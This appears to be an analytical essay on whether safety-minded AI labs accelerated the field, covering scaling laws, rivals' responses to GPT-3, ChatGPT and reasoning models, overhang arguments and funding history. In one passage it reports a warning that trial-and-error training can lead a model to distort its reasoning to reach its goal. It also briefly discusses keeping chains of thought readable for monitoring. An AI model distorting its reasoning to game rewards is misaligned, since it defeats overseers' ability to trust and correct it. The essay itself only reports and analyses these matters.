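A lab that changes the field's direction might do good even while speeding it up. Several researchers at DeepMind hoped for this when they argued for language models over agents that learn by trial and error in virtual worlds. Trial-and-error training rewards an agent for reaching a goal by any method, so the agent may learn methods that nobody wanted or understands. Language models start from human writing, and Anthropic argued that they already learn a lot about human values from it and that larger models should learn those values more easily. The company also disclosed that its future founders had another motive for training GPT-3 besides scaling laws. They wanted to move the field towards AI that could read and write, because it would be easier to experiment with systems that could engage with human values.

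Marks, the Anthropic researcher who debated these questions with Ngo, agrees that language models are safer than what developers might otherwise have built. He mentions their readable reasoning, and says many people credit their good behaviour to "persona selection", the idea that training brings out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate from text, and that developers can try to make it a decent one.

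Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that language models turned out to be a crucial bottleneck for AI in general, so anyone who accelerated them on safety grounds was directly accelerating capabilities. The alternative, DeepMind's work with virtual worlds, might have been more dangerous at the same level of ability, but it might also have taken many more years to reach that level. Defenders of the choice have to show that the safer design of language models was worth the lost time, and nobody can test how far DeepMind's approach would have gone in the 2010s.

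The two approaches have also merged since then, because developers now train language models by trial and error to solve hard problems. Pachocki warns that after enough of this training, a model that starts out with aligned thoughts can learn to distort them to reach its goal. In 2023 Anthropic hoped to avoid such problems by rewarding models for following steps that people understand and approve of, and perhaps by training them only in this way. OpenAI's approach to the chain of thought is nearly the reverse, since it rewards the outcome and leaves the steps alone so that they continue to reveal the model's reasoning. Language models may still be the safer path, but the labs have not settled on how to keep them that way.

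### Moving early avoids an overhang

The last argument is that faster development now could be safer than waiting. If developers hold back while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, they build up an overhang of unused computing power that someone may later exploit all at once. Moving sooner would use up the easy gains and make later progress more gradual, which would give people more time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

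In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes two versions of this argument from Paul Christiano. Christiano wrote that low investment in language-model agents creates "dry tinder", because money will pour in once the incentives rise. He therefore expected that investing more now would significantly slow progress later. He also argued that anyone who slows scaling will face faster scaling afterwards, from a lower starting point. He would prefer training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

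For example, suppose the most anyone could spend on a training run is $100 billion. If developers already spend $10 billion, their spending can suddenly jump at most tenfold. If they spend only $1 billion, it can jump a hundredfold, which could take them past several dangerous levels of ability before they had studied any of them.

Ngo replies that progress takes time, so starting earlier usually lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would speed up its own development gradually, which implies that early progress compounds. Early progress slows later progress only if some other input, such as the supply of chips, holds the field back. But people in AI safety found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding too. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", since the limiting factor is always whatever safety-minded people haven't yet decided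 to work on.

Hardware was the most likely real limit, because factories take years to build, but Ngo doubts that it stayed fixed either. According to figures he cites, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. This fits Ellen's point that chipmakers respond to demand, so using up an overhang also helps to rebuild it.

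His final point concerns a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but several people in the field, including Christiano, take it seriously. If they are right, a shortage of chips would not slow later progress, and the work that the overhang argument justified has brought the world closer to a sudden jump. Marks, who finds most of Christiano's other arguments solid, conceded that the ones about overhang "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect", and credited this point in particular.

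Despite the concession, a sudden release of unused computing power could still be dangerous if the supply of chips grew independently of AI's success. But supporters of the overhang argument need evidence about what limits progress at a given time, and they often assumed the limit instead of providing that evidence.

### How 80,000 Hours weighs the two sides

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) addresses people deciding whether to take a job at a lab, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". The review draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts, and its advice depends more on the job than on the labs' general theory.

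80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, governance and information security may be among the best ways to reduce the danger from AI, even at a company that is making things worse overall. Staff there can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders. But most jobs at these companies, including those in sales and fundraising, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is not to take work that mainly speeds up AI development, though it allows exceptions. It guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, even research that speeds up the field.

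80,000 Hours also rejects the excuse that a company would hire someone else anyway. The person who gets the offer will probably do the job better than the next candidate, which means more harm if the work is harmful, and high salaries suggest that the companies are short of talent. One adviser it quotes defended some capabilities jobs as a way to learn. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, the adviser reasoned, so one more person would add only a six-thousandth to the field. But the adviser said this reasoning did not apply to significant labs or funders.

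The review is more sympathetic than Ngo to the overhang argument, accepting that slowing down now could make later progress faster and more dangerous. It says that Altman's large ventures in computing power cast doubt on his sincerity but don't disprove the argument. 80,000 Hours also discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

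### A break-even calculation

Illustrative numbers show how much extra safety work a lab would have to bring about to make up for the time lost by speeding up AI development. Suppose the whole field does 10,000 researcher-years of work a year. Without the lab, dangerous AI arrives in six years and 2% of the work goes to safety. With the lab, it arrives in four years.

safety work = years × researcher-years per year × safety share

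Without the lab, the total is 6 × 10,000 × 2%, or 1,200 researcher-years. With it, four years at the same 2% would give only 800. The share has to rise above 3% for the total to exceed 1,200, which means the lab has to add more than 100 full-time safety researchers to the 200 the field would have had anyway. People who would have done similar work elsewhere don't count towards the 100.

The answer depends heavily on the amount of acceleration. If the lab brought dangerous AI forward by only six months, the field would have five and a half years, and the share would need to pass about 2.2%, which would take about 18 extra researchers. The required share would also fall if Anthropic is right about frontier models. If access to them made each year of safety research one and a half times as productive, four years at the original 2% would match the 1,200.

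However, the total doesn't show what kind of safety work people do. A commenter on *What just happened?* distinguished legible problems, which companies and politicians can easily see, from illegible ones, which are harder to recognise and less commercially useful to solve. Companies will eventually work on legible problems because they want products that behave as intended. Moving faster reveals these problems earlier but leaves no more time to solve them once they appear. It also leaves fewer years to work on the illegible ones.

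Suppose that without the lab, 600 of the 1,200 safety researcher-years would have gone to illegible problems. With the lab, the safety share doubles to 4% and the total rises to 1,600, but only a quarter of that, or 400, goes to illegible problems. Total safety work has grown by a third, but work on illegible problems, which companies are least likely to solve, has shrunk by a third.

Another commenter thought the argument went too far, because a problem can be legible enough for a company to work on it but not legible enough for the world to stop until somebody solves it. An early start on legible problems may therefore still matter. Marks would probably also value the 600 years less. He thinks practical applications help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones, and that people overrate their ability to recognise progress by argument alone. If he is right, some of the work that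 the lab displaced would have led nowhere, although the first commenter thought even a record of dead ends would be useful once the danger became obvious.

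## What rivals did after each breakthrough

Any estimate of how much a lab sped up AI depends on what its rivals were already building and what they did once its results came out. OpenAI's language models are the best-documented case. Two books by journalists, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draw on interviews with people who took part. Anyone can also compare the dates and sizes of the models that rivals built afterwards.

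### A forecast, then a demonstration

OpenAI's first GPT model attracted hardly any attention in 2018. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and at first released only part of it. Hao reports that GPT-2 won over people inside OpenAI, where many researchers had doubted that work on language would lead very far. Although it had only learned to predict the next word, it could also do some basic summarising and answer some questions. Amodei began to think that larger language models might be the fastest path to AGI.

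In January 2020 OpenAI published a reason to expect more of the same. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, the technical term for its error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). When they chose the best size of model for each amount of computing power, the loss followed a simple rule:

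loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

Here C again stands for computing power. Increasing it tenfold reduces the loss to 10^(−0.050), or about 89%, of its original value. A hundredfold increase reduces it to about 79%, and halving the loss requires roughly a million times as much computing power.

Those are poor returns, but the rule held over a hundred-million-fold range of computing power. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends failing at the upper end, though they noted that performance must eventually level off.

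The steadiness of scaling laws matters a great deal to whoever approves the budget. Suppose a team wants $10 million for one training run. In most research, the manager learns little until the money is spent. With a scaling law, the team can first train models with a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the planned computing power, for about $111,000 in total. If the three results fall on a line with the expected slope, the team can extend the line to the full run. A loss of 3.0 at one hundredth of the scale would imply a loss of about 2.4 for the $10 million model. If the results don't fit the line, the manager has lost about 1% of the budget. The team can also use the line to estimate how far behind the company will be if a rival spends $100 million.

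The manager can't learn from the formula what a model with a loss of 2.4 will be able to do. GPT-3 partly answered that question. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and began offering outside developers access in June. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Hao reports that Amodei insisted on training it with all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues wanted to scale up in smaller steps.

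Before OpenAI, a team at the Chinese company Baidu had noticed that the returns from scaling were regular. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites the team's 2017 paper, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, by Joel Hestness and colleagues. Nobody responded to that paper by building a model like GPT-3. Perhaps OpenAI's name carried more weight, but Hestness's team also had no spectacular model to show afterwards, and computing power cost more in 2017. We can't tell from this history which explanation is right, but it does show that the forecast alone was not enough to start a race.

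### The mistake that rivals copied

Other developers copied one of OpenAI's errors, which is the best evidence that they were following it rather than reaching the same conclusions independently.

A developer with more computing power can train a larger model, use more text, or both. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the extra power to make the model larger. By their formula, a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

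In March 2022 a DeepMind team revised OpenAI's scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so a tenfold increase in computing power calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. It traced part of the disagreement to OpenAI's training schedule. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to a model during training, and this works best when the schedule matches the length of the run. OpenAI had used one schedule for every model, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Many of OpenAI's test models were also very small.

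The DeepMind team then tested its own rule. It trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using as much computing power as DeepMind had spent on its 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Its figures stand out beside those of the models that came before it:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
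| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion | 168 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing and Gopher differ up to threefold in size, yet their developers trained all three on nearly the same amount of text as GPT-3. Teams working independently would have been unlikely to settle on the same amount, especially one that was too little for models of their size. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the 2020 scaling law had led the field to train ever larger models, and that many developers had followed GPT-3's training set-up. LaMDA doesn't fit the pattern, which suggests that Google was following its own plans more.

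The copying shows that OpenAI influenced how its rivals built large models. They might still have built large models without it, perhaps better ones.

The correction did not discourage scaling, because labs could now expect a better model for the same money, and one that was cheaper to run. It also came from another safety-focused lab, DeepMind, which had gone from following OpenAI's recipe to improving it for everyone. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which attempted to replicate DeepMind's analysis, challenged the confidence intervals around some of its estimates. But Chinchilla beat Gopher in a direct comparison, and that result does not depend on the exact scaling exponents.

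### DeepMind's turn to language

DeepMind had the strongest reasons of any rival to ignore all this. In an excerpt from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine, Hassabis says he misjudged language models for two reasons. First, he thought words mean little without experience of the world, so a system could read all of Wikipedia and still not know what it is like to pick up a glass. DeepMind's original business plan had listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among influential mistakes. Second, he expected human life to be too varied for the available text to cover, but the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet seemed to be enough.

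Hassabis says it might have gone differently: "we downloaded fourteen trillion words, and the result was pathetic". An argument could address his first doubt, but his second was about a quantity, so somebody had to train large models to find out. OpenAI paid for the early experiments, and DeepMind could read the results for free.

However, the change at DeepMind began before GPT-3. In 2019 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher there, argued in a talk to colleagues that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that almost nobody at the company apart from Legg sympathised with that view. Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI in October of that year and had more success. Mallaby writes that Irving knew OpenAI had already developed models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he could tell them to do better, and they knew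 he had come from OpenAI.

Irving also brought "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI and reproduced for DeepMind. The paper answered Hassabis's first doubt. Irving reasoned that the people who write texts have experienced the world, so their language already contains much of what they learned from it. Hassabis later came to a similar view, though he emphasised what models learn from the people who test them.

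DeepMind then put more resources into this work because of GPT-3, according to Hao. Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started on Gopher within months, in 2020, and DeepMind announced it in December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing models of its kind on many tasks, particularly questions about specialised subjects.

Hao writes that Irving arrived around the time of the GPT-3 launch, but by her own dates the two events were eight months apart, so the memo can't have been a reaction to GPT-3. Mallaby calls the aggressive scaling that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured the "starting gun" of the race, but he was writing about GPT-2, and Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling it up. At DeepMind, an insider with private knowledge convinced some colleagues, and a public result helped them get the computing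 power. That sequence doesn't look much like a famous lab impressing the public.

### Google, Meta and China before and after ChatGPT

Hao describes a similar split elsewhere, where researchers took GPT-3 seriously but executives mostly didn't. Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had overtaken them with the Transformer, a neural network design that Google had introduced in 2017. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its scattered computing power and train one giant model. In Hao's account, Google's leaders took up the idea only after ChatGPT came out.

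At Meta, researchers asked for resources to build large language models, failed to interest their managers, and gathered what computing power they could. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, thought that scaling alone would soon reach its limits. In May 2022 Meta released OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Meta came closest to the frontier that month, when its largest training run was about a sixth the size of the leader's.

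Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu also became more interested in large models after GPT-3, but Hao says the companies treated them as one more research project and didn't suspend others. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which appeared in December 2021, had 260 billion parameters.

Her account makes Google look more hesitant than it was. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that took about eight times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. Google's leaders had clearly approved a very large investment in language models by then, but they had not released a general chatbot to the public, even though the company's LaMDA model was designed for conversation.

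OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management declared a "code red", and ten weeks after ChatGPT's release the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Baidu released one in March 2023. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the combined organisation launched the first Gemini model in December. Hao writes that Mark Zuckerberg came to regret sitting out the trend and directed Meta's full resources towards it. She says Chinese companies and investors began eagerly funding enormous models because they could now see how to earn the money back.

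Rivals took a year or more to announce models on the scale of GPT-3, but only a few months to respond to ChatGPT. The second response was faster because in 2022 several companies already had the models but no pressing reason to release them. ChatGPT gave them a reason by showing that ordinary people wanted such a product. OpenAI's reputation probably contributed little to the quick response, since executives could try the program themselves and watch its user numbers grow without having to trust the company's judgement about AI.

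The money quickly went into training. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, Google's PaLM 2 about a third as many, and Anthropic's Claude 2 about a fifth. By these estimates, the three companies with the largest known training runs of 2023 included two safety-focused labs, OpenAI and the barely two-year-old Anthropic.

### Could only OpenAI have done it?

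Hao argues that the race could only have started at OpenAI, because it had rich founders, an unusual ideology, and Altman's drive and talent for raising money. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however good, would have got $1 billion for a technology without clearly explaining what it would look like and what it was for. Ngo objects that the price of computing power was falling, which implies that somebody less daring could eventually have afforded the same experiment.

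Several companies were already scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared:

- In August 2019 Nvidia announced that it had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters using its Megatron-LM software.
- In October 2019 Google published T5, with 11 billion.
- In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. This was about three weeks after the scaling-laws paper, which is too soon for the model to have been a response to it.

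The largest published language model grew more than tenfold in the year after GPT-2. If that pace had continued, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size in about February 2021, nine months after OpenAI did.

Nine months is probably too low, because these projects weren't all independent of OpenAI. Nvidia had enlarged GPT-2's design. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and may have known more about its plans than the public did. T5 is better evidence because it continued Google's own research, which included BERT, a language model from 2018. Each tenfold step also costs much more than the last, and by Hao's account this is where executives outside OpenAI held back.

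The longer record of computing power supports Ngo's side. Cottier and colleagues found that Google's labs led in the size of training runs for much of the 2010s. Google's largest run grew about ten-million-fold over 11 years, or a little more than fourfold a year, which is close to the average for notable AI systems. OpenAI's grew tenfold a year for six years, but so did Meta's. Meta was not founded to make AI safe, so an ordinary technology company could evidently also grow that fast from a small start.

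DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which played board games, had set the frontier when OpenAI caught up with it. Chips would have kept improving without OpenAI, but it is less clear that companies would have used so many of them on text. In that respect, OpenAI may have changed the field's direction more than its speed.

Ngo's objection shows that Hao's "only" is too strong, but other companies could still have taken several years longer than OpenAI, which is enough for the critics' argument. As a rough calculation, if the boldest of those companies would have risked only a tenth of what GPT-3 cost, and the price of computing power halves every two years, it would have had to wait between six and seven years before its budget was large enough. If better methods also halve the computing power required each year, the wait drops to a little over two years. Both rates are assumptions, and the second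 depends on how many people are working on language models, which GPT-3 itself increased.

The likely delay is shorter for ChatGPT than for GPT-3, because other companies were already building similar chatbots. In 2022, Anthropic already had Claude and DeepMind had Sparrow. Both came from safety-focused labs, but other companies had chatbots too. Google had LaMDA, and two of the engineers behind it had left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Character.AI did not cause a code red at Google, though, so the surge in funding might not have come until some company attracted a huge general audience.

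OpenAI seems to have brought forward models on the scale of GPT-3 by more than nine months, and quite possibly by two or three years. Hao's stronger claim, that such models would never have appeared elsewhere, is hard to reconcile with T5 and PaLM.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model that its developer had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This time rivals took months to respond. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, previewed its own reasoning model in November, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released the finished version of its model, R1, in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research Bob McGrew says the technique reached these three companies "just in a few months".

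Rivals needed two to five months to release what had taken OpenAI about three years. McGrew dates the first serious development of the idea to 2021, after Anthropic's founders had left. Pachocki recalls that the first results to convince him it would scale came in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to absorb the thought that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetimes.

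Rivals built their own reasoning models without seeing how o1 reasoned, because OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought from users. Pachocki says this was mainly to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring, and secondarily to stop rivals from training their own models on it. But rivals could still see that the method worked, which may be the most valuable fact for a company choosing between several research directions.

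Some rivals had also already made substantial progress of their own. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, in January 2022. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek described the training method it later used for R1, which it had already tried on mathematics problems. McGrew himself mentions reading academic papers and realising that researchers had rediscovered something OpenAI found long before.

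People outside the large labs had found pieces of it too. According to *What just happened?*, an independent researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream, and seems to have kept fairly quiet about it to avoid accelerating AI. The commenter from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team says he pushed hard for EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, not to publicise the technique either. He now doubts this made a difference and isn't sure he would do it again.

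McGrew's account may explain why the followers caught up so fast. A new technique, he says, often leaves many easy improvements to make in computing power, data and algorithms. The most interesting difference between o1-preview and its successor o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was that o3 could use tools while it reasoned. OpenAI had wanted this when it was training o1 but needed six months to make it work. A company that starts while many of the obvious improvements remain can gain ground quickly. McGrew expected every lab to make reasoning its focus for 2025.

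The evidence for a guiding-star effect is therefore strong for what rivals worked on, but weak for how much sooner they succeeded. OpenAI's release helped turn reasoning from one promising line of work into everybody's priority. But DeepSeek had already published its method, so it is hard to believe the rest of the field was still three years away.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs the result and corrects its own mistakes. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI followed with a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google with Gemini CLI in June. Anthropic appears to be another lab that set the direction for its rivals.

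But Cognition, a start-up with no particular safety mission, had preceded Anthropic by demonstrating its coding agent Devin in March 2024. Release dates can also be misleading even when the order is clear. In October 2024, Anthropic offered a model that could operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Three months later, OpenAI launched Operator, which did much the same in a web browser. When friends asked McGrew whether he had seen Anthropic's version coming, he replied that the two companies' researchers had been "working on that together" before the split. One of the two people on the original project went to Anthropic, and the other developed Operator at OpenAI.

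The two labs were working from a shared plan, rather than copying each other or discovering the idea independently. McGrew says that in 2020, when he, Amodei, Sutskever and others were looking at the newly trained GPT-3, the roadmap was already fairly obvious to them. They would train larger models, add images, work towards a model that could use a computer, and experiment with giving models more time to think. Anthropic's founders knew this roadmap when they left OpenAI. Some of the later similarity between the two labs' work therefore comes from plans made before Anthropic existed, and the three months between their products mostly reflect when each team got an old plan to work.

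The wider adoption of coding agents also looks too simultaneous to be the result of companies copying one another in turn. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, observes that coding agents really took off at OpenAI in 2026, as they did for "pretty much everyone else". Better models would produce that pattern without any copying, because every company with a model that makes few enough mistakes to work unattended for an hour has the same reason to use it.

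### Automated AI research

Coding agents led directly to the next shared goal, a fully automated researcher. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made such a system its "North Star" for the next few years. The company wanted an AI "research intern", able to handle tasks that take a person a few days, by September 2026, and a complete system of many cooperating agents by 2028. Pachocki described the result as a whole research lab inside a data centre.

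By September, agents had changed how OpenAI's staff worked. Fortune reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues' technical problems because agents now handled most of them. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning was only a very small share of the work they gave to agents.

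Rivals had started similar work before OpenAI's plan became news. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that had improved some of the code used to train the company's Gemini models. Anthropic had been pushing hard to automate alignment research for about a year when *What just happened?* appeared in August 2026. Ngo suspects that Leike had a significant part in this. Leike had led an OpenAI project, announced in 2023, to build an automated alignment researcher, and he moved to Anthropic in 2024. The idea spread between the labs when a person who believed in it moved, as had happened with computer use.

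The idea of self-improving AI is also much older than any of these companies' plans for it, so no lab needed a rival's breakthrough to think of it. In 2008, two years before DeepMind existed, people in AI safety were already debating how fast such an AI might advance.

A lab can still affect how soon others expect recursive self-improvement to work. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that, based on internal results, he strongly expects the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could try ChatGPT and check the scaling law with small models of their own, but they can't inspect these internal results. They have to decide how far to trust Pachocki, so a lab's reputation should matter most here. A rival that believes his forecast can act alone by buying more chips, but if it follows his call for slowdowns, it risks that the others won't.

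## What the money and the recruits followed

Investors often have to back a lab before they can check what it will produce, so the lab's reputation could matter even more to them than to its rivals. People who feared AI or knew the founders funded much of the early work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Far larger sums came later, mostly from investors who had seen a model work or customers pay for one.

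### The first backers

DeepMind's first large investor was Peter Thiel, who met its founders through Yudkowsky. Musk put in $5 million in 2012. In a report on the business of generative AI, the journalist Brian Merchant writes that Hassabis got Musk interested by describing the risks AI posed to humanity. Google bought the company for $500 million in 2014, although Musk had tried to talk Hassabis out of selling. DeepMind had no product by then, but it had built a program that taught itself to play Atari video games. Concern about AI risk helped DeepMind raise its first few million dollars, but the Atari program probably did more to attract Google.

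OpenAI's founders expected their cause to help the lab. In November 2015, while they were planning the launch, Musk suggested writing the announcement for a general audience because he saw value in "having the public root for us to succeed". He wanted a second, more detailed version for recruiting. Merchant suspects that Musk and Altman also hoped to hold back Google, which then dominated commercial AI along with Facebook.

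OpenAI received far less in donations than the $1 billion its backers had pledged. It said in 2024 that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about AI risk, promised $30 million over three years in 2017, which would be about a fifth of that total. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. The grant is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's public reputation, since Karnofsky knew these people far better than an outsider could.

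### What persuaded Microsoft

In the spring of 2019 an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. He said "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue" and that he had told investors the company would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to make money. Merchant thinks a decade of low interest rates had made investors unusually tolerant of such answers.

Microsoft was then deciding whether to invest. According to Hao, Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, were already in favour, but Bill Gates was not. OpenAI's robotic hand and its program for the computer game Dota 2 had not excited him. He wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions about them.

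GPT-2 was nowhere near that, but some researchers wondered whether a larger version, trained on tasks that at least resembled the ones Gates cared about, might persuade him to be neutral. In April 2019 a small group flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and Hao writes that the demonstration swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July.

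In this account, Gates asked for something useful, and the researchers improved the demonstration until it looked useful enough. OpenAI's caution plays no part in it. Scott had another reason. In an email to Nadella and Gates that June, he said he was very worried about how far Google had pulled ahead in AI. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's competition case against Google.

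The investment also led some of the people who had joined OpenAI for its cause to leave. In a profile of Anthropic for the investor site Contrary Research, William Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a report that the split at OpenAI followed disagreements over the company's direction after the Microsoft deal.

### Anthropic, from donors to the stock market

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic said the money would pay for "computationally-intensive research", so its backers knew they were funding large models. The second round raised $580 million in April 2022. Anthropic said Bankman-Fried led that round and listed Tallinn, two of Bankman-Fried's close colleagues, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder worried about severe future risks, as other investors. Anthropic had nothing on sale at the time and about 40 employees, so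 the round came to more than $14 million per employee.

Other investors might have paid for the first round. In February 2022 Cohere, a language-model company without a comparable safety mission, raised $125 million. Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, raised $225 million that spring. This supports Tallinn's view that he and Moskovitz were replaceable. But neither company raised close to $580 million, and it is less obvious who would have replaced Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. In 2024 its administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, and an Abu Dhabi state fund was the largest buyer in the first sale.

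By then Anthropic was raising money differently. In April 2023 TechCrunch published details of an investor pitch in which the company proposed a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the best then available. It expected to spend $1 billion on the model over 18 months and to use about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had already used twice that many. Anthropic was promising investors that it would catch up with the leader and then pass it, and it warned them that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone else to catch.

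Spark Capital, a venture firm, led the $450 million round that followed. Anthropic announced that Yasmin Razavi, a Spark partner who invests in fast-growing software companies, had joined its board. She praised its mission to build "reliable and honest AI systems", a goal that would appeal both to people who fear AI and to businesses that want software that works. Google had invested about $300 million a few months earlier, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September.

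Revenue soon became large enough to explain most of the company's price. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (the current pace extended over a year) at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. The later rounds can be set beside it:

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
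| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | about $1.7 trillion | $81 billion | 21 |

The May figures are from Anthropic (2026). Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that round, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the IPO as the largest in history and reports that the shares, sold at $83, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a closing price of just over $97. The table's valuation is an estimate from that price. The $81 billion is run-rate revenue at the end of October, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*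 (2026).

Between September 2025 and May 2026 the valuation rose about fivefold while revenue rose about ninefold. Investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue, so they can't have been adding much for a good reputation. The ratio of valuation to revenue usually falls as a company grows, so the drop could hide a steady premium for reputation. But OpenAI, whose reputation for caution was weaker by then, had a higher ratio. Its last valuation was $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), when it was taking in about $2 billion a month, so its ratio to annual revenue was roughly 35.

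*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) argues that investors paid a premium for safety between 2021 and 2023, and that this premium should now shrink because safety limits lose Anthropic customers. The list of early backers fits the claim about a past premium, at least up to 2022. But Dubach doesn't measure the premium, and the company's 2023 pitch to investors was already about capability.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's models slipped against their competitors while its reputation for safety stayed much the same. Revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this disappointing because revenue grew "only" 45% over the previous quarter. He blames customers' dislike of several new Claude models and the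 strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he mentions that the season may also have mattered. Customers seem to have responded to how well the models worked.

Safety could still bring in money through those customers. InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which have more to lose than most individuals if a model leaks data or deletes files. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to the company's brand and warns that a failure could damage businesses' trust. If the analyst is right, some of the revenue in the table comes from Anthropic's reputation for safety. But a bank that wants a dependable model is paying for the product's reliability, and it might buy an equally reliable model from a company that has no view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

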